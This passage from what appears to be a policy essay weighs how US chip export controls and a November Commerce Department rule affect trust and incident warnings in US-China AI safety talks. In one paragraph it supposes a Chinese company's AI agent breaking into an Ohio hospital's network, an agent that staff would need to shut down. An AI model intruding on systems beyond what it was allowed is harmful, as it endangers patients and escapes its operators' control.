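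The opposing argument is that export controls destroy the trust that talks need. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is asking for openness about AI risks while trying to deprive Chinese developers of the chips they need to compete. Chinese officials may suspect that safety is a pretext and that Washington would use anything they revealed to design the next control. The new reading of the 2023 rule strengthens that suspicion by showing that an American assurance about what is legal can change.

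Some trust is possible despite the chip controls. Xi accepted the Lima statement at a meeting where he also complained about the controls, and his government agreed to the incident channel while they were in place. Scientists in the two countries have also continued to work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and has remained so, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

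The November rule could nevertheless discourage Beijing from giving honest warnings. Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agent, running on rented American chips in Malaysia, breaks into the computer network of a hospital in Ohio. To give a useful warning, Beijing would have to name the data centre so that its staff could shut the agent down. The Commerce Department would then learn that the data centre was serving a Chinese customer, possibly in breach of the rule, and the company could lose its computing power. Beijing would therefore have a reason to stay silent even if it trusted Washington not to retaliate for the break-in.

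The two governments could remove that reason by agreeing not to use incident warnings to enforce export controls. Bessent is well placed to offer this, since his department directed the rule and he leads the talks. He would probably face opposition in Congress, where John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes".
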